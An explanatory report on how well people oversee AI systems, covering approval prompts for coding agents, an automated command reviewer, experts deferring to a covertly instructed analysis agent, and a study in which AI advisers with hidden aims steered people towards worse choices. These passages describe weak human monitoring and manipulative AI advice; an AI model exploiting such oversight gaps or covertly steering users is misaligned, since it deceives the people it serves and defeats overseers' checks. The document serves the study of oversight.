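The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio of how often it appears in dangerous commands to how often it appears in harmless ones. If one in five dangerous commands deletes files on a shared server, but only one in 50 harmless commands does, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of danger. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general formula that also includes the benefits of correct decisions.

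Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewer should then stop an action only if the evidence is about 10 times (999 ÷ 100) as likely if the action is dangerous as if it is safe. About 99 in 100 of the actions that only just meet this threshold are safe, but stopping them is still barely worthwhile because a miss does so much more harm.

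The table shows what this rule implies for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Stop the action if the evidence is at least | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 to 1 for danger | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 times | even | 84% | 16% |
| 10,000 times | 10 to 1 against danger | 98% | 56% |

The reviewer in the first row approves 98.4% of all actions and lets through more than half of the dangerous ones, even though they are doing the job as well as someone of their ability can. Claude Code's users, who approve 97% of prompts, could be reading as carefully as that reviewer. They may reject 39% of plans partly because rejecting a plan is a minor inconvenience compared with hours of misdirected work.

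But approving nearly everything is reasonable only if misses do fairly little harm. If a needless stop takes a programmer one minute and a wrong deletion loses a colleague a 40-hour week of work, a miss wastes 2,400 times as much time as a needless stop. The same reviewer should then stop about 29% of harmless commands. Few programmers would put up with that, which is another reason to make deletions reversible.

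### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people doing a task that imitated baggage screening missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Unlike the decline in Mackworth's clock-watchers, this prevalence effect doesn't depend on how long someone has been watching, and it occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

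People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this effect seems to come mainly from a higher threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The size of the shift in threshold is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

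Raising the threshold makes sense when targets are rare. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of other images when half of the images contain a target. To make as few errors as possible when only 1% do, they should miss about half of the targets, which is more than Wolfe's participants missed. But missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag needlessly, and Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments don't easily adjust their thresholds to the costs of different errors. If reviewers adjust for how rare danger is but not enough for how much harm it does, they will approve too much.

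Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets similar feedback each time an approved command runs and nothing breaks. So feedback may help people learn to recognise dangerous commands, but also lead them not to expect any.

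Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. The researchers spread them over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study.

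The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the study session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the session. The radiologists may therefore also have been better at telling scans with cancer from scans without, but 100 scans are too few to be sure. The session also differed from normal work in other ways, such as the absence of real patients.

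How often people miss a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dangerous commands also come in many kinds. A programmer may see a risky deletion every week but a command that sends a password to an outside server only once in a career.

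### Wandering minds and hasty answers

Mind wandering, as well as a higher threshold, may explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

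The finding depends on people's reports of their own attention, and the study did not control when their minds wandered. The targets were also much more common than dangerous commands, appearing in 10% of displays even in the "rare" condition. If the explanation is right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help much, because someone who isn't thinking about a command can't judge it, however strict their standard. A break or a more varied task would be more useful.

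People also miss rare targets because they answer too fast. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people often notice such mistakes themselves and will correct them if the task allows it. Most approval prompts don't allow this, because the command runs as soon as the programmer approves it. A delay of a few seconds with a cancel button would let programmers take back an approval, but it would help only those who had seen the danger.

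### What Anthropic's testers approved

In the trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, the 1,053 paid testers worked in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to the dangerous command, which never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands (937). The table shows how their decisions overlapped.

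| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the automated reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Having a person read every prompt would have added just over half a percentage point to the automated reviewer's catch rate. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

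About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change. The drop among testers is the best available measure of what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", the loss of attention in people who approve many actions in a row. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, and may have been less careful from the start.

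Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the trial is also hard to apply to everyday work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or colleagues to protect and knew less about what a command would affect. People might be more careful with their own work.

The most important gap is still the missing false alarm rate, without which a hit rate of 13.6% could mean very different things:

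- If testers refused one harmless prompt in 1,000, their d′ was about 2, the same as that of the reviewer in the earlier table, and their threshold was very high.
- If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do with prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8.
- If they refused 13.6%, their d′ was 0, and they were no better than chance.

The fall during sessions is ambiguous for the same reason. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which would be expected if many had stopped reading. But if they went from refusing 3% of harmless prompts to refusing 0.5%, their d′ stayed the same and they had only become more reluctant to refuse. An employer would need to know which had happened to choose a remedy.

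Anthropic did measure both kinds of error for an earlier version of the automated reviewer, using other data. The quick first pass blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 actions in which an agent had really gone too far. After the slower second pass, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9 for the first pass and 3.6 for both together, so the second pass made the reviewer better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones, but also less likely to block either kind. With only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate after both passes could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

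The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own settings and may have used each setting for different kinds of work.

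By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Without an automated reviewer, these users' commands would often have run with no review.

Despite its gaps, the trial is strong evidence against relying on an approval prompt for every command. Even a reviewer of modest ability should stop far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands when missing one would do serious harm. The trial is weaker evidence about a programmer who reviews a few important changes to a system they know well.

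### Would more reviewers help?

An employer might ask several people to check each command and go with the majority. This works only if each person is right more than half the time. If three people each catch a dangerous command with probability *q*, independently of each other, the chance that at least two of them catch it is:

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

If each reviewer has less than a 50% chance of catching a dangerous command, a majority vote of three independent reviewers will catch fewer dangerous commands than one reviewer working alone. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the majority would catch only about 5%. If any one of the three could stop a command, they would catch about 35%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

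*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real judgements. Students looked at images of white blood cells and decided which were "blasts", a kind of cancerous cell. When only 10% were blasts, individual students missed 51% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Combining answers cannot remove the students' shared reluctance to call a cell a blast.

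### Changing how often reviewers meet a target

If rarity makes people too reluctant to report a target, an employer can show them more targets. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images to compete for small prizes. A third of the images had known answers, and participants were told after each of these whether they were right. The researchers set the share of blasts among these images at either 20% or 50%, but blasts always made up 20% of the other images.

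People who saw more blasts among the images with known answers missed fewer blasts in the other images but raised more false alarms, as we would expect if their threshold had fallen. The prizes gave them a reason to lower it, because their scores depended only on the images with known answers. Overall, blasts rose from 20% to 30% of the images they saw.

The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. With 20% blasts among the known images, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the other blasts, whichever way they answered. The researchers then used the known images to correct the probabilities, first for each person and then for averages of nine people. The corrected averages missed about 9% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. Simple majority votes among nine people who answered yes or no missed 28% of the blasts.

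The correction worked because people's answers contained more information than their yes-or-no decisions used. The average probability for a blast was often below 50% but still higher than for most healthy cells, so lowering the cut-off caught many of the blasts that had been missed. A company could similarly ask reviewers to rate how risky each command looks, then choose the cut-off itself. It would need enough commands with known answers to set the cut-off well, and the method would not help if reviewers had stopped reading the commands.

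### Planted test items

Airports in many countries already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners who do badly have to take more training. Besides measuring performance, the system may improve it by making threats seem more common.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. Students searched displays for letters. In one experiment, the targets were a T and an O, and each appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 displays with a planted target to 150 ordinary ones. When four-fifths of the planted targets were the same letter, students' hit rate for that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.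 False alarms stayed very rare. Planting targets helped even when students did not learn which displays were tests, although those who received feedback did better overall.

The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common planted target, which may explain this. A company that plants risky deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting deletions without helping them notice a leaked password. Becker and colleagues point out that real threats in baggage also vary widely, and that planting every kind often enough may be impractical. However, letters are much simpler than weapons or commands, and people may generalise better when the planted items belong to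 a familiar category.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan.

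Reviewing enough planted targets to keep people alert would also take a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. To make dangerous actions 10% of what reviewers see, a company would have to plant 1,100 more, which would take over nine hours to read at 30 seconds each. Planting about 90 would bring the share to only 1%, the level at which Evans's radiologists missed 30% of cancers. But 90 would be enough to measure how often reviewers miss dangerous actions, so planted items are more practical as a test of reviewers than as a way to keep them alert.

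### High-stakes changes

Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves, meaning changes to the live systems that customers depend on. This seems odd given how little people caught in the trial, where even testers who were shown the dangerous command early in a session let it through more than four times out of five. The advice makes sense only if such a review is very different from answering one more prompt, with a reviewer who knows the system, has time to read the change and sees few enough changes to take each one seriously.

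An automated reviewer could help by choosing which actions people review. With the error rates that Anthropic reported for its earlier version, it would block eight of the ten dangerous actions in 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would read about 48 instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Blasts made up a similar share of Epping's images, and individuals still missed more than a third of them. The two dangerous actions that the automated reviewer didn't block would go ahead without anyone looking at them.

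## Does an expert's judgement stay independent when an AI does the analysis?

A reviewer with 48 actions to read instead of 10,000 has time to think about each one, but that time helps only if the reviewer can form a view independently of the AI. A reviewer who adopts the AI's view will agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that the AI is right.

Suppose an AI system and an analyst each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. The analyst adopts the AI's answer on some questions, and on the rest the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's.

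| Questions on which the analyst adopts the AI's answer | AI errors that the analyst disputes | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% |
| Half | 40% | 86% |
| 72% | 22% | 83% |
| All | 0% | 80% |

If a fully independent analyst agrees with the AI, the chance that the answer is right rises from 80% to 94%. If the analyst adopts the AI's answer on 72% of questions, agreement raises it only to 83%. The analyst is as able as before and still signs every report, so a manager who sees only the signatures can't tell whether the analyst judged independently.

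### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

When an expert works with an AI agent, the agent usually writes the code and the expert is supposed to make the important decisions, such as what to measure. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on whether experts actually make those decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who give the full account in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what.

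Each participant used Claude Code for about an hour to analyse invented records from a farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether the board should extend it to every farm or end it. The board was looking for a gain of about 3% to 4%.

On the way they faced four choices, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

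| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how farms' productivity changed over time |
| Farms to assess | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |

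A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue for that option. They also instructed it to be honest, to leave the data alone and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The researchers told participants none of this, and nobody guessed it.

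Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so people who ignored the agent would have chosen it about half the time. Someone who followed the agent on 72% of choices and picked at random on the rest would also choose its option 86% of the time.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

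Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. A regulator would therefore learn little by asking overseers whether they made a decision themselves, even if they sincerely said yes.

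### How small choices decide the result

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, a difference at least this large would appear in about 7% of such trials. A trial with only 50 participants could easily miss a real effect of that size.

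The agent also influenced recommendations indirectly, through the four earlier choices. Knowing only which options the coin flips had assigned to the agent, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is easy to see how an earlier choice could change the recommendation. If the advisory service raises both yields and costs, the gain in yield per hectare may pass the board's threshold while the gain in yield per unit of cost falls short. The agent may therefore influence even an analyst who weighs the final number carefully, if the analyst has already accepted the steps that produced it.

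This is a problem for organisations that let an agent do the analysis and leave the final decision to a person. The cooperative's board could debate the recommendation for hours without learning that a different measure of productivity would have reversed it.

### Persuasion or deference?

The participants may not have done anything wrong. Every option was defensible, the agent gave honest reasons, and few people have strong views on how to weight farms. It is reasonable to accept a capable colleague's good argument when you have no opinion of your own.

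The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. All 50 participants in the trial had an agent, so the people without one were a separate group and may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also benefits from this comparison. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to rely on the agent's code, though not to let the agent decide which outcome matters most to farmers.

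It is hard to call this reasonable persuasion, because the agent would have talked most of the same people into the opposite choice. Someone who is weighing arguments should want to hear the other side at some point, but the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and participants often didn't ask. On 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

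Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. A further experiment could test this by having the agent give the best case for both options and then state a preference. If people still chose whatever it preferred, they would be deferring to it, while a spread of choices would mean that its one-sided arguments had been the main influence in the original experiment. Another useful test would have a human colleague make the same arguments, because people might follow a colleague just as often. The Greek teachers, for instance, left much of a harsh marking error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it.

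Whether the AI persuades the expert or the expert defers to it, the recommendation rests largely on one opinion. A board that treats it as the combined judgement of an expert and a machine will trust it too much.

The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent influences people, because the agent in the trial had instructions to take a side. It also used only one task. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started, so the plan is a weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis to fit the results. But an effect of 72 percentage points is too large to depend much on such choices.

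### When everyone has the same adviser

The agent favoured particular options even without instructions to take a side. An unmodified version chose the same five options in 91% of repeated runs. In ordinary use, the agent would push most analysts the same way, whereas the coin flips in the trial pushed them in different directions.

Suppose two analysts work separately, and each makes four choices between two options. If each is equally likely to pick either option when working without AI, they will make the same four choices one time in 16. If they both use an AI agent that always favours the same options, and each goes along with it 86% of the time, they will make the same four choices about one time in three. Anyone who treats their matching reports as independent confirmation will be misled.

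Kahneman might have welcomed this consistency between analysts because it means less noise, but reducing noise reduces error only if there is a right answer. When several analyses are reasonable, disagreement between analysts is useful because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the method.

Reviewers can't easily tell from a finished report whether the analyst's beliefs shaped its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas. The agents reached different and often opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Forty-two human research teams had already analysed one of the data sets, on immigration, and the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different ideologies. Yet 78% of the agents' reports won approval from a majority of independent human experts.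 The experts had no obvious mistakes to find because each report followed a plausible method.

Miao and colleagues suggest using agents to reveal this variation. An organisation could run many agents, record the choices each one makes and see how often the conclusion changes. The farming cooperative might learn that only half of the sensible analyses show a big enough gain, which would be more useful to its board than one confident recommendation.

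### Advisers with a hidden aim

Neither option in the farming trial was wrong, but Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested AI advisers that tried to steer people towards a worse choice. PNAS published the experiment in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it.

The 233 participants considered decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The adviser had a profile of the participant's personality.

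One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second group had an adviser with a hidden aim, which the researchers had written into its instructions as a score. The adviser would get 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best one. A third group had an adviser with the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

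The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that a participant preferred a bad option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people with a neutral adviser preferred a bad option (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to 56% (odds of 5 to 4). The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

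Most participants still found the advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 97.5% found the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 79% for the one with added tactics. The lower ratings suggest that some people sensed a problem, and a few said, unprompted, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. But a hospital or company would probably be satisfied with a tool that 79% of users called helpful.

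The decisions were hypothetical. One of the bad options was a product that didn't exist, and people spending their own money might check for that. The participants also weren't experts in what they were deciding. The experiment is good evidence against using satisfaction surveys to test whether an AI's advice serves its users, but it doesn't show how often a specialist would miss the same bias.

### A third system?

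Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose that Kahneman's two systems are no longer enough and add a System 3, "artificial cognition that operates outside the brain". System 3 can support a person's own thinking or replace it. They call replacement "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* contrasts it with offloading, in which people use a tool such as a calculator to aid their own reasoning.

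Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

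In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 when they were wrong. Access also made people more confident, even when the assistant had led them to a wrong answer. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payments for correct answers and feedback. These conditions changed how well people did, but wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy.

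If the gains and losses stayed the same size, consulting the assistant would improve accuracy overall as long as the assistant was right more than 37.5% of the time, so these results don't show that people would be better off without it. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator had a similarly mixed effect.

Anchoring explains only part of this. An anchored estimate usually lands between the anchor and what the person would otherwise have said, but someone who copies "10 cents" hasn't adjusted at all. Anchoring also gives no particular reason to expect people to become more confident.

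KIberblick also uses anchoring to explain the farming trial, noting that the agent gave its view on 77% of choices before the participant had taken a position. That order may well have mattered, but unlike the wheel of fortune in the classic anchoring experiment, the agent also gave participants arguments that they later repeated as their own. Nor does anchoring explain well why some participants who already had a view switched to the opposite one.

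Automation bias is a stronger rival to the theory. Psychologists had already used it to explain why the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions. "Cognitive surrender" usefully extends that idea from gauges and alarms to reasoning, because a chatbot can answer almost any question. To be more than a new name, System 3 would have to predict something that automation bias does not, such as people scrutinising an AI's answer less than the same answer from a friend or a textbook. Shaw and Nave's experiments don't test this, because they compared people who had AI help with people who had none.

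Wharton Executive Education (2026), describing its own researchers' work, presents System 3 as missing from Kahneman's framework. But Kahneman used his two systems as a way of talking about how one person thinks. A chatbot is a source of answers, and the person still has to decide, quickly or carefully, whether to accept them.

### Do experts lose their skill?

These experiments have lasted a couple of hours at most. Over months, people who rely on AI may also become worse at the task itself, which would leave them with less independent judgement for checking the AI's work.

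The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

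Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it. The true fall in the detection rate was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

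Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to a highlighted screen and searched less thoroughly when nothing was highlighted, rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose that skill. The habit of searching thoroughly should be easier to restore than a lost skill, for example through regular periods of work without the AI. Researchers could test which was lost by showing the same doctors recorded examinations and asking them to classify growths already in view.

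Most of the available evidence on programmers is about what they fear. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Others reported learning faster and taking on kinds of work they used to avoid. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, which suggests they were still getting some practice at judging the rest. The study didn't test their skills, so it can't show whether those skills had declined.

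### Does expertise protect people?

In the farming trial, participants with more research experience, more education or higher self-rated expertise were not reliably less influenced by the agent. Experts could still be harder to mislead than beginners. All the participants had some training in the methods, and 50 people are too few to reveal modest differences between them.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found clearer signs that expertise protects independent judgement. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with the same AI agent. Eight rated themselves highly expert in data science, and the other 12 counted as novices. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task taken from the company's hiring process.

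The task contained a trap because the data did not record who had left, and the written brief said so. An agent asked to do everything at once would use some of the figures in the data to make up a label for who had left, then use the same figures to predict that label. This is like defining a sick patient as one with a temperature above 38°C, then finding that temperature predicts sickness. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but it had not predicted who left. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

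Experts broke the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and directed its methods more often than novices did. On questions about the work they had just done, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Two experts but no novices realised that their model was circular. However, three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several subagents, never looked at their reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

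It took participants time to use their own judgement. The seven who understood their work best completed an average of 30% of the required output, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could assess. One data scientist answered every question correctly but finished an eighth of the task. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

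The sample was small and came from one company, and Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The half-hour limit also made the conflict between understanding the work and finishing it sharper than it would be over several days.

Ma's participants could have noticed a real error, of a kind that data scientists learn to look for, but the farming analysts had no error to find. To notice the agent's influence, they would have had to ask why it had chosen one reasonable option over another. On Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, practice would not teach them to do this, because analysts rarely find out what the other option would have shown.

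Employers can also discourage experts from using what they know. If Ma's company had ranked these 20 people by how much they finished, two designers who produced complete notebooks would have come top. Neither realised that the data didn't show who had left, and neither could explain how their model worked.

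## Do explanations, warnings and forced reflection help?

In Ma's study, experts questioned the agent's assumptions more often than novices did. Designers and employers have tried to get other reviewers to do the same by having the AI explain its answer, making people think before they see the answer, warning them that the AI makes mistakes, or holding them accountable for the result. These methods can stop people from accepting wrong answers, but they can also take time or lead people to reject right ones.

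### Explanations

Suppose a bank's software explains that it refused a loan because the applicant's income fell for eight months. A loan officer who knows the applicant was on parental leave can see at once what went wrong. With only a refusal, the officer wouldn't know where to look. But the explanation helps only if the officer reads it and judges whether it makes sense.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the most telling words of a review or a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

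On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw its main reasons. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, they helped people catch the AI's errors, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious to readers anyway.

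Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the best evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often, but their final answers were no more accurate, since people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

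### When checking is easier than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations often fail because they save no work. Someone shown a few highlighted words in a review still has to read the review to know whether the AI has understood it. The paper's five experiments, with 731 people, used a task in which an explanation could save a lot of work. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

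The highlighted route made people accept fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes, but it made no noticeable difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace the route themselves. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

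Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, so people will check it only if checking seems worth the trouble. In simplified form, it is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking corrects the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong about one maze in five and checking always reveals the right exit, checking is worth 10 cents a maze at the higher rate of pay and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

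This account fits both sets of experiments. Bansal's explanations hardly made checking easier, while the highlighted route made it much easier in a large maze. The account may also explain why money helped in the maze experiments but not in Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment. People could find the way out of a maze by trying harder, but they couldn't work out how many African countries were in the United Nations that way.

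The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a command takes 30 seconds, and missing a dangerous one creates 40 hours of work for a colleague. Reading 1,000 commands takes more than eight hours, so it saves time overall only if the programmer catches more than about a fifth of the dangerous ones. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught 13.6%. If an explanation let the programmer check a command in five seconds, reading them all would take less than an hour and a half, and catching one dangerous command in 25 would be enough.

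The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because a wrong route always crossed a visible wall. But an AI agent can give a plausible reason for deleting the wrong branches. A list of the branches, showing who last worked on each and when, would probably help the programmer more than a paragraph of reasons.

### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

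The researchers tried three forcing designs, in which participants had to ask for the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately.

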